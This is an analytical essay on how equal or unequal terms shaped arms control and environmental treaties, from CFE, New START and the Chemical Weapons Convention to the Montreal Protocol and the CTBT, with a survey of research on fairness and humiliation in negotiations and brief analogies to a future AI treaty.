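The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) applied parity to alliances. The sixteen members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty came into force. The treaty allowed each group up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The eastern group had to cut more because it had many more tanks and guns. The Soviet Union reduced the cuts it had to make by moving tens of thousands of weapons beyond the Urals before it signed. NATO had kept navies out of the talks.

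The treaty worked very well in that the parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons and each group inspected the other's bases for years. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union followed in December. In 1992, eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance of 13,150 tanks, and Russia received 6,400.

The drafters had defined the two groups by the alliances of 1990, and the definition did not change when countries switched sides. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 but remained in the eastern group on paper. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia did the same in 2004. Together these six countries were allowed 6,850 tanks. NATO's members could therefore legally hold 26,850 in the treaty area, more than four times Russia's allowance, although the treaty still limited each group to 20,000.

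The parties had tried to repair this in November 1999, when they signed an adapted treaty at a summit in Istanbul that set ceilings for individual countries instead of blocs. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as Russia had promised at the summit. Russia replied that those promises were not conditions of the treaty. In 2007 it listed further grievances, including NATO's enlargement, planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania, the absence of the Baltic states from the treaty, and limits on where it could station forces inside its own borders. It suspended its participation that December.

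Russia's complaint about the ceilings was legally correct but overstated the threat, because NATO's members had cut their armies far below what the treaty allowed. The limits on forces inside Russia probably mattered more to its generals, who had been fighting in Chechnya. Moscow also bore much of the blame for blocking the adapted treaty, which would have removed the bloc ceilings. Still, the original treaty gave Russia a simple and accurate grievance for years, which a rule for recalculating the ceilings whenever a state changed alliance could have prevented. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and NATO's members suspended it in response.

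### New START and what followed it

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) adds that the treaty capped launchers at 800, whether or not they were in use, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

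Unlike the equal ceilings in SALT II, these required larger cuts from the United States than from Russia. When the treaty came into force in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads on 882 missiles and bombers. Russia declared 1,537 on 521 and was already within both limits. Republican critics complained that only the United States had to reduce. They also objected that the treaty left out shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 and asked the administration to seek talks on tactical weapons, but no agreement resulted.

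Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia argued that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its inspectors from reaching the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia, so the two sides' inspection rights were equal only in the text. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he could not allow American visits to nuclear sites while NATO was helping Ukraine fight Russia. The inspection dispute by itself looks solvable, since the two governments could have arranged flights and visas, but the war made it a useful reason for refusing inspections.

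New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, and that the United States never formally replied. On 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Each country can therefore still match the other's restraint, but neither has a legal right to check whether the other is keeping to the limits.

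American officials explained the end of New START by saying that it had burdened the United States more than Russia. Representative Brian Mast (2026), who chairs the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, wrote in January that Russia had exploited the treaty's terms while the United States was constrained by them. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty had covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He described the gap in tactical weapons as an "intolerable disadvantage" and welcomed "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint".

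That last phrase is hard to reconcile with a treaty that set the same limits for both sides and, for most of the time it was in force, gave them the same inspection rights. DiNanno's figures depend on counting tactical weapons, much as the Soviet claim in the 1970s depended on counting aircraft in Europe. He had a better argument about the period after 2023, when Russia had stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors.

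### China and three-way talks

China was the other reason the United States gave for letting the treaty lapse. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Rubio called bilateral models obsolete because China had gone from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020 and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030. He said future agreements had to cover both of America's "nuclear peer" rivals.

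Beijing has long replied that it is not a peer. In 2020, the United States and Russia had about 6,000 warheads each and China had roughly 300, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. That year the Chinese official Fu Cong mockingly offered that China would join the next day if the Americans would "come down to the Chinese level", The Washington Times (2020) reported. He said he knew this would not happen, and accused Washington of using China as a pretext for leaving New START. The American negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, argued that a three-way deal had the best chance of avoiding a three-way arms race. A day after Fu's remarks, the administration said it welcomed China's apparent openness to talks, according to The Washington Times, although Fu had ruled them out unless the Americans cut first.

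The Chinese position was much the same in February 2026. In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, Ambassador Shen (2026) called it "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to ask China to join trilateral talks. He said the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, and the others could join later. He also argued that disarmament was more than a "game of numbers" and proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. This promise would bind them all equally, whatever the size of their forces. It would require little change from China, which already has that policy, while the United States relies on the threat of first use to protect its allies.

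China cites its small arsenal as its reason for staying out of arms limits. The argument is strong but getting weaker. In 2020 China had one warhead for every 20 American ones, and by 2025 it had about one for every nine. Most of its warheads are thought to be in storage, so counting only deployed warheads, as New START did, would show a wider gap, while counting new silos would show a narrower one. The argument is also somewhat circular, because staying out of limits has allowed the arsenal to grow.

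Each familiar treaty design has problems when the parties are as unequal as the United States, Russia and China. A freeze would hold China at about a ninth of the others' totals. A fixed ratio would also keep China below the others, and would write the ranking into the treaty. An equal ceiling at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would respect China's status, but it would allow the build-up that the United States wants to stop. It would also leave the United States facing 3,100 warheads with 1,550 of its own if Russia and China acted together. American officials who worry about this are repeating a version of the Soviet argument of the 1970s, that a country with several nuclear rivals is not secure at parity with one of them. China could make the same argument, because it also has several nuclear rivals.

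Nuclear talks have continued without producing limits. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva in late February and suggested bringing in Britain and France, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. President Trump called again for three-way negotiations after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 19 November he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint statement promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*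 (2026), and Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals.

Two details from Shenzhen suggest that China's position may be flexible. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. Trump also told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to halt their build-up if America cut 2,000 weapons, which he said would be "a hard thing to do". The omission may mean nothing, and only Trump has described the offer. If the offer was real, though, China has moved from refusing on principle to proposing a figure that the two governments could negotiate.

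*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. China would then accept the present gap, relying on a promise that the larger powers would reduce their forces later, much as the non-nuclear states did in 1968.

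## 1987–2016: one rule for all, with different schedules

Kimball's freeze would rely on a promise of later cuts, whereas two treaties of the late twentieth century included the later steps and their dates in the text. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for every party, and the states that had stockpiles agreed to destroy them on a timetable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives developing countries extra time and money to carry out the same phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals as everyone else. Neither treaty has a permanent privileged class like the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and both have nearly eliminated what they set out to eliminate.

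### A chemical ban without exceptions

Article I of the convention, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, forbids "each State Party" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons under any circumstances. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed an exception that would let the United States keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined. Other governments objected that this would create a second NPT, and he dropped the idea in May 1991. By then American commanders had little use for poison gas, so they gave up less by accepting equal terms than they would have with nuclear weapons. That limits the convention's value as a precedent for a technology that the great powers prize.

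The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers every party, but only those with chemical weapons have to destroy them. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and Russia's 40,000 tonnes and the United States' 28,000 or so made up most of the total. Each possessor had to destroy 1 per cent of its most dangerous weapons within three years of the convention's entry into force in 1997, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten. Under the convention's *Order of destruction*, the executive council reviews each possessor's plan against this sequence. If one party starts with 40,000 tonnes and another with 1,000, this schedule leaves them with 22,000 and 550 after seven years. The first still has forty times as much, but the gap has shrunk from 39,000 tonnes to 21,450, and both governments know when it should reach zero.

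Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state normally pays to destroy its own chemical weapons, though the United States gave Russia about a billion dollars towards a destruction plant at Shchuchye. The convention also makes a state responsible for chemical weapons it abandoned in another country, so Japan has had to finance the destruction of shells that its army left in China in 1945. A treaty with identical rules for all thus gave China a remedy for a past wrong.

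The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All parties vote equally in its annual conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms. Regional groups nominate the members, and some seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in each region:

| Region | Seats | Normally for the largest chemical industries |
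|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 41 seats thus depend on industrial weight, as measured by published data. Each of the 41 members has one vote, and a decision of substance needs 28 votes. The great powers have no veto and no guaranteed place. Russia failed to win re-election to the Council in November 2023, though it remained a permanent member of the UN Security Council. A country whose industry grows can claim one of the 16 seats without an amendment to the convention, whereas the NPT's privileged class is closed to new members.

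### Inspections and export controls

Each party declares plants that handle more than a threshold amount of certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors routinely visit some of them, so large industrial countries receive more visits than small ones. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the inspectors as international civil servants drawn from all regions. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the parties inspected each other. International inspectors suit a treaty with 193 parties, most of which could never send inspectors of their own.

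The convention also lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. The accused state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours.

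The host can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit the analysis of samples and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The United States had grown more cautious about intrusive inspection, as it had in the INF talks, and pressed for these protections in the last years of the negotiations.

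No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks finding nothing and may expect a challenge in return. The formal rule of equal access has therefore hardly been tested in practice, even when Britain and others accused Russia of poisoning people with the nerve agent Novichok, which Russia denied.

The first complaints about compliance concerned powerful states. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The convention gives no party that right of refusal, so the United States gave itself by statute an exception it could not have obtained in the treaty. Both the United States and Russia then missed the final extended deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. The parties voted 101 to one to let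 them finish under closer reporting. Iran, whose soldiers had died in Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. The delays had real technical and environmental causes, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria, by contrast, lost its voting rights in 2021 after investigators found that it had used chemical weapons while a party to the convention. Using chemical weapons is a far graver breach than destroying them late, so the difference in treatment was justified, although Iran could still point out that no weak state had received such patience over a deadline.

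Export controls caused a longer quarrel. In 1985, after Iraq had bought chemicals and equipment from Western companies, a number of governments formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export licences. It now has about forty member countries, most of them rich. Article XI of the convention says that parties should not keep trade restrictions on one another that are incompatible with their obligations, and Iran, Pakistan and other developing countries argued that the group's controls were such restrictions. They had accepted inspection by an international body, yet the group's members could still deny them chemicals for ordinary industry. Members answered that Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to judge their customers.

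Both arguments have a basis in the text. The club's main weakness was that a country could comply fully with the convention and still be denied membership and subject to the controls. India, once a critic, joined the club in 2018 and could then help set the rules. Egypt stayed out of the convention because Israel had not joined the NPT.

### The ozone treaty's ten-year delay

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, starting with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 industrial countries used most of these chemicals, while China and India were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The original text of *Article 5*, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country delay each control for ten years as long as its annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person.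 For a country of a billion people, that limit was 300,000 tonnes a year, about what the United States used at the time. A few large countries could therefore have cancelled much of the treaty's benefit without breaking it, and China and India stayed out.

In London in 1990, the parties used money, votes and the threat of lost trade to persuade China and India to join. The amendment, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), created a Multilateral Fund and kept a ban on importing CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and on exporting to them from 1993. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries ended almost all CFC consumption by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

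The amended text also linked each group's duties to the other's. Under paragraph 5 of the version now in force, published by the Ozone Secretariat, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" effective finance and technology transfer. If the money falls short, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it is unable to comply. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country. The NPT gives non-nuclear states no comparable remedy when the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

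Later agreements applied the same method to the CFCs' replacements. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. It has three main schedules:

| Group | Base years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
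| A few developing countries, including India and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Developing countries get a further concession that the percentages don't show. A developing country's starting point is its average HFC use in the base years plus 65 per cent of its baseline for an older family of coolants, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). If it used 100 units of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 200, its starting point is 230, and an 80 per cent cut still leaves it 46. The later base years also give it time, and some reason, to increase its HFC use before its starting point is set.

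Countries could choose the slower developing-country schedule only with the other parties' agreement. Donors and philanthropists had put together $80 million, which Imperial Valley News reported would go only to developing countries that accepted the faster schedule, with its 2024 freeze. Countries therefore partly chose their own group, but wealthy Qatar and Kuwait ended up in the most lenient one while China, much poorer per person, accepted the earlier date. The Gulf states cited their extreme heat, which makes cooling harder to replace.

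### A fund with two majorities

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, industrial countries pay into the Multilateral Fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments. The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a factory would have spent 2 million dollars on a new production line anyway and a CFC-free line costs 2.6 million, the incremental cost is 600,000 dollars. This rule keeps the payments from becoming general aid. It also spares the recipients from paying to fix damage that richer countries had mostly caused.

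Before 1990, a decision to tighten the Montreal Protocol's controls needed a two-thirds majority of the parties that also represented at least half of total consumption, so the heaviest users of CFCs could together block it. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a majority in each of two groups, developing and industrial countries. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the protocol's 198 parties and could reach two-thirds by themselves, but each group now needs the support of more than half of the other.

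A committee run on the same principle spends the money. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, it has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries, and the two groups take turns providing the chair each year. The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting and a majority of each group. If all fourteen vote, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

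This committee gave the recipients a real share of power over the donors' money, which the World Bank, with its weighted votes, did not. The donors kept power over the total, which depends on what they will pay. The replenishment for 2024–2026 was a record 965 million dollars. In 2025, the United States repeatedly complained that this had been too high, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported. The protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million, of which 335 million was carried over, allAfrica reported.

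The carry-over partly supports the American complaint, because the fund had not spent all its money. But 695 million is only about 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate. If projects stall for lack of money, developing countries can invoke the clause that ties their duties to finance, and the protocol's bargain will be harder to sustain than when contributions were growing.

### Fixed lists in the climate treaties

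The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but those that have polluted more and can afford more should do more. The convention applies this principle through lists of countries. Annex I lists the industrial countries of the time, including the former Soviet bloc, and all other countries count as developing. A shorter list, Annex II, names the industrial countries that must also help developing countries pay.

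This division was reasonable in 1992, when the average American emitted about eight times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person and the rich countries had been burning coal for much longer. But the 1995 Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries in the next agreement. A U.S. Senate preamble printed in June 1997 objected specifically to exempting China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. The following month, the Senate resolved that the United States should sign no agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". A later Wisconsin Legislature resolution recorded the vote as 95 to 0.

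The resolution, known as Byrd–Hagel after its sponsors, allowed unequal cuts. A smaller or slower Chinese target could have met its first condition if it began in the same period, but the Montreal Protocol's ten-year exemption would not have. The second condition was that an agreement must not seriously harm the American economy. Senators from coal and manufacturing states worried about this as well as fairness, so it is hard to know how many would have supported a treaty that gave China a modest target.

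At Kyoto in December 1997, American negotiators accepted a binding emissions target of 7 per cent below 1990 levels, alongside 39 other industrial nations, according to the Congressional Record (1998). The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* reported that they had arrived proposing only a return to 1990 levels. Developing countries took on no targets. President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption of China and India. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* still applied the Senate's test before the 2009 climate summit.

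Resentment grew because the lists stayed the same as countries' incomes and emissions changed. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006 and now emits more than twice as much. Singapore and Qatar remained off Annex I, while the poorer Bulgaria and Ukraine were on it. The convention allowed amendments, but it set no income or emissions threshold for moving a country from one list to the other, and a country that benefited from the old classification had no reason to volunteer. American politicians could therefore tell voters that they were being asked to subsidise a competitor indefinitely. Chinese and Indian diplomats replied that other countries had mainly caused the warming already under way, and that their own people still used less energy per head than Americans.

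The Paris Agreement of 2015 stopped using lists of countries to decide who must make commitments. Every party chooses its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. Developed countries "should" lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, and others should move towards such targets over time. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers found "shall" in the sentence on developed countries, which could have required Senate approval, and the French hosts changed it to "should" as a technical correction. No country had to accept a target set by another, so China and the United States could join as equals.

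Letting each country set its own pledge made the Paris Agreement easier to reach, because it removed most of what the parties had been arguing about. But a country that misses its target breaks no legal limit, and the pledges together have fallen well short of the agreement's temperature goals. Complaints also continued. When President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, he objected that China could increase its emissions for years, although both countries had written their own pledges. This design would be close to useless for a ban on dangerous AI, since one party's weak pledge could endanger every other party.

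### Identical duties in the test-ban treaty

A treaty can also give every party the same duty from the same day and still favour those that moved first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which governments finished negotiating in 1996, forbids any party to carry out a nuclear explosion. By then the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 nuclear explosions, while India had carried out one.

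The five could use their test data to check computer models of existing warheads. They could also run subcritical experiments, which compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the treaty would cover such experiments and simulations, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said the draft was not comprehensive because it banned only test explosions. In early 1996, according to the Acronym Institute, she had also proposed tying the treaty to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports that India and Iran complained in June that disarmament no longer seemed to be the treaty's aim.

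The nuclear powers could answer that the ban constrained them too, because simulation helps to maintain a tested design but is a poor basis for trusting a radically new one. A ban on all simulations would also have been nearly impossible to verify, because inspectors cannot see what a weapons laboratory is calculating. India was right that the treaty preserved the nuclear powers' lead, but its own version might not have removed that lead, because the five would have kept the knowledge they gained from earlier tests.

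The rule for bringing the treaty into force offended India further. It required 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify first. The negotiators added it after India had said it would not sign. In August Ghose told the conference that the rule denied a sovereign state its right of voluntary consent, according to the United Nations (1996). The rule could not legally force India to join, but it made India publicly responsible for holding up everyone else. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it wanted to keep its nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 supported his suspicion, though they did not refute Ghose's account of whom the treaty favoured.

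India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. It has still not come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, even though the United States had carried out more tests than any other country, because opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or maintain old warheads without testing. A country may thus dislike a freeze that preserves its lead as much as the countries behind it do.

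For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to ban new training runs above a certain size but leave existing models in use. The country with the best models when the ban began would keep them, along with the experimental results behind them.

### When a delay becomes a rank

Unlike Japan's naval ratio, the ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries something they had asked for. The delay also had an end date, after which India and Germany would face the same limit. A government could present it at home as time to catch up, without admitting that its people deserved less.

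But the stronger side may come to see these delays as a privilege. Each delay in the ozone treaty is temporary, but the group of countries receiving them hardly changes. The consumption test looked only at years before 1999, so later growth did not remove a country from the developing group. China kept its place as the parties added HCFCs and then HFCs, each with a new grace period. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, some Republicans opposed this treatment of China, and the Senate adopted a largely symbolic statement that China is not a developing country, according to TRT World's *US ratifies Kigali deal to limit hydrofluorocarbons use*. The amendment still passed comfortably. American companies expected to sell the new coolants, and China had a date for its cuts, unlike under Kyoto.

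The weaker side can value the label "developing country" separately from its benefits. In September 2025 China said it would seek no new special treatment for developing countries in World Trade Organization talks, but insisted that it remained one. The label places China alongside poorer countries and outside the group expected to pay. A rule that ended the extra time once a country's income or consumption passed a stated figure would have answered much of the senators' complaint without a vote on whether China is a developing country. China might well have refused such a rule in 2016, when it could already see that it was approaching the threshold.

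## Research since 2012 on whether unequal terms and humiliation wreck agreements

No single case can settle whether humiliation breaks treaties. For instance, an insult to its people, an economic slump and a new military strategy all pushed Japan to leave the naval treaties in the 1930s. Since about 2012, political scientists have tried to separate such causes by comparing many agreements, compiling statistics on defeats and running experiments. They have fairly good evidence that humiliation makes people more willing to fight, and weaker evidence that equal terms make agreements last. Very little of this evidence concerns arms control, and the best-developed theory of why arms control fails does not consider humiliation.

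### Fair procedure and fair terms

A government can object to how a treaty was negotiated or to its terms. Researchers call fairness in the negotiations procedural justice, and fairness in the division of benefits and burdens distributive justice. The Allies violated both at Versailles by dictating unequal terms. Japan accepted unequal terms at Washington in 1922, but its delegates felt respected during the talks.

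Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman have done much of the statistical work on this distinction. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin (2010) coded sixteen agreements from the early 1990s for four principles of distribution: equality, proportionality, compensation and need. If two states were dividing a pool of AI chips, equality would give them half each, and proportionality might divide the chips according to what each had paid in. Compensation would favour a state that had suffered from earlier export bans, and need would favour one whose hospitals were short of computers. They also rated how difficult each conflict was and how well the agreement held over five years. Agreements built around principles of justice held up better in difficult conflicts, and equality accounted for most of the effect.

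Albin and Druckman's *Equality Matters* (2012) also examined procedure, scoring civil-war negotiations for transparency, fair representation, fair treatment and voluntary consent. Talks that better met these standards tended to produce agreements based on equality, and those agreements lasted longer, while agreements based on the other three principles did not last longer. Fair procedure therefore seemed to help mainly because it accompanied equal terms. The pattern held whether or not one side was much stronger, which makes it more relevant to a treaty between unequal powers.

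With sixteen cases, however, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so reclassifying one or two agreements could change the result. The sample also includes only talks that produced an agreement. And causation may run the other way, because parties that already want peace are more likely to treat each other fairly and offer equal terms.

Angola shows how hard it is to separate the effect of fairness from other reasons an agreement fails. Its government and the UNITA rebels signed the Bicesse Accords in 1991 and were at war again in late 1992, after UNITA's leader lost the presidential election. The cause could have been the terms, which gave the loser very little, or weak monitoring, since the United Nations had sent only a few hundred military observers to watch two armies, neither of which had fully disarmed.

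Wagner and Druckman, again using sixteen cases, found that equal terms went with stable agreements, which in turn went with durable peace, but that economic stability did not follow. Druckman and Wagner (2019), in *Justice Matters*, analysed fifty peace agreements and found the same chain, from fair procedure to fair terms to a stable agreement to lasting peace. The larger sample makes a fluke much less likely, but it doesn't show which way the causation runs. Civil wars also differ from arms races. Former enemies in a civil war usually have to merge their armies and live under one government, so an equal share of power protects each of them. Two countries under an arms treaty keep separate armies, and equal numbers may leave one of them exposed.

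Albin and Druckman studied ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations in *Bargaining over Weapons* (2014). Fair procedure had a strong effect on the effectiveness of the bilateral talks, but not of the multilateral ones. Half of the bilateral cases largely accounted for the effect, so the main statistical evidence on fairness in arms control comes from about five negotiations. That evidence also concerns the effectiveness of talks, and effective talks can still produce a treaty that one side leaves ten years later. The result gives American and Chinese negotiators some reason to take care over procedure, which requires little of them, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they need equal limits.

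### How people use a strong bargaining position

Experimenters, unlike historians, can vary bargaining strength at will. In *Fair is Fair* (2015), Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun combined a laboratory bargaining game with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the wars. They first sorted participants into "prosocials", who care about the other person's payoff as well as their own, and "proselfs", who mostly care about their own. According to their 2014 appendix, they then compared the offers people made, whether partners accepted them, and which pairs failed to agree.

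Suppose two players are dividing 10 dollars. If they fail to agree, the stronger gets 4 dollars and the weaker gets 1. The stronger player could demand almost 9, because the weaker would still get slightly more than 1 by accepting. Prosocials in strong positions used this kind of advantage less than proselfs did, which helps explain why some pairs avoided breakdown more often. But prosocials who met persistent selfishness retaliated and began to behave like proselfs.

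A weaker state might therefore reject a profitable offer because the stronger state is exploiting it, even if the treaty text contains no insult. But the game involved small sums and individuals who were not accountable to anyone. Also, a country cannot choose a prosocial leader for its rival.

People also disagree about what fairness means. Powers, Kertzer and colleagues surveyed a national sample of Americans for *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2022) and found that some think of fairness as equality and others as equity, meaning that each party's reward matches its contribution. Those who emphasised equity were much more sensitive to whether other countries carried their share of a burden. An equal ceiling on chips would fit the equality view, and a ratio based on investment would fit the equity view.

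National loyalty also affects these judgements. In another national survey, Brutger and Rathbun (*Fair Play?*, 2020) found that both equality and equity mattered a lot to Americans' support for trade deals. They called the pattern "myopic fairness" because people notice unfairness mainly when their own country comes off worse. If Chinese citizens judge the same way, a treaty that slightly favours each country on a different measure could still seem unfair to both publics.

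### What humiliated states and people do

Joslyn Barnhart has produced the main statistics on humiliation. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), she used records of territorial change to examine what great powers did after a public humiliation, such as losing land against their will. They were more likely to seize territory afterwards, including from countries that had nothing to do with the loss. A review published by the International Security Studies Forum gives her two reasons: disrespect causes anger and a wish for revenge, and governments want to show strength so that nobody thinks them weak. If the state that humiliated them is too strong to attack, they turn on a weaker one.

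Her main example is France, which lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and then conquered much of Africa. Humiliation probably contributed, but it was not the only cause. Britain was also expanding in Africa without having lost a war, and Bismarck encouraged French expansion there to distract France from Alsace.

In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, Barnhart also found that humiliated states were more likely than others in similar circumstances to intervene abroad, quarrel with other governments and pursue advanced weapons, sometimes decades after the humiliation. The finding on weapons matters for an AI treaty because a humiliated country could easily come to want advanced AI as a symbol of its recovery. A humiliated government could also keep to the treaty's chip limits but become more aggressive elsewhere, such as over a border.

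But these statistics concern lost wars and lost territory, which hurt a country in many ways besides its status. A state that has lost a province may want another for its mines or voters. A treaty negotiated in peacetime is much milder, and Barnhart did not test whether equal terms would have prevented the reaction. She argues that humiliated states often withdraw for a time, and that some later return to fight while others accept a lower position. Rathbun and colleagues note that it seems hard to predict which a state will do.

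Experiments can isolate the effect of humiliation better than historical records can. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson 2022) uses survey and laboratory experiments in which humiliation over one matter could carry over to decisions about an unrelated one. If humiliated participants become more aggressive on the unrelated matter, they cannot be responding to something they learned about the opponent, so the humiliation itself must have changed what they want. Masterson argues that this change shrinks the bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to conflict.

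In a simple example, two states dispute territory worth 100. Each expects to gain 50 from a war and lose 20 fighting it, so each will accept anything above 30, and any split between 30–70 and 70–30 can work. If one public is humiliated and values the satisfaction of fighting back at 15, its government will need at least 45, and the range of workable splits narrows from 40 points to 25. If fighting back were worth more than 40, no split would satisfy both sides.

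Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) reports an experiment on political and military leaders attending a course at Harvard's Kennedy School. Fear of losing status made them more inclined to keep putting money into a failing investment, but feeling powerful reduced this effect. If the result carries over to treaties, an insecure government would find it harder than a confident one to back down from a public demand for equality. However, the participants risked money in an exercise, without voters or rivals watching.

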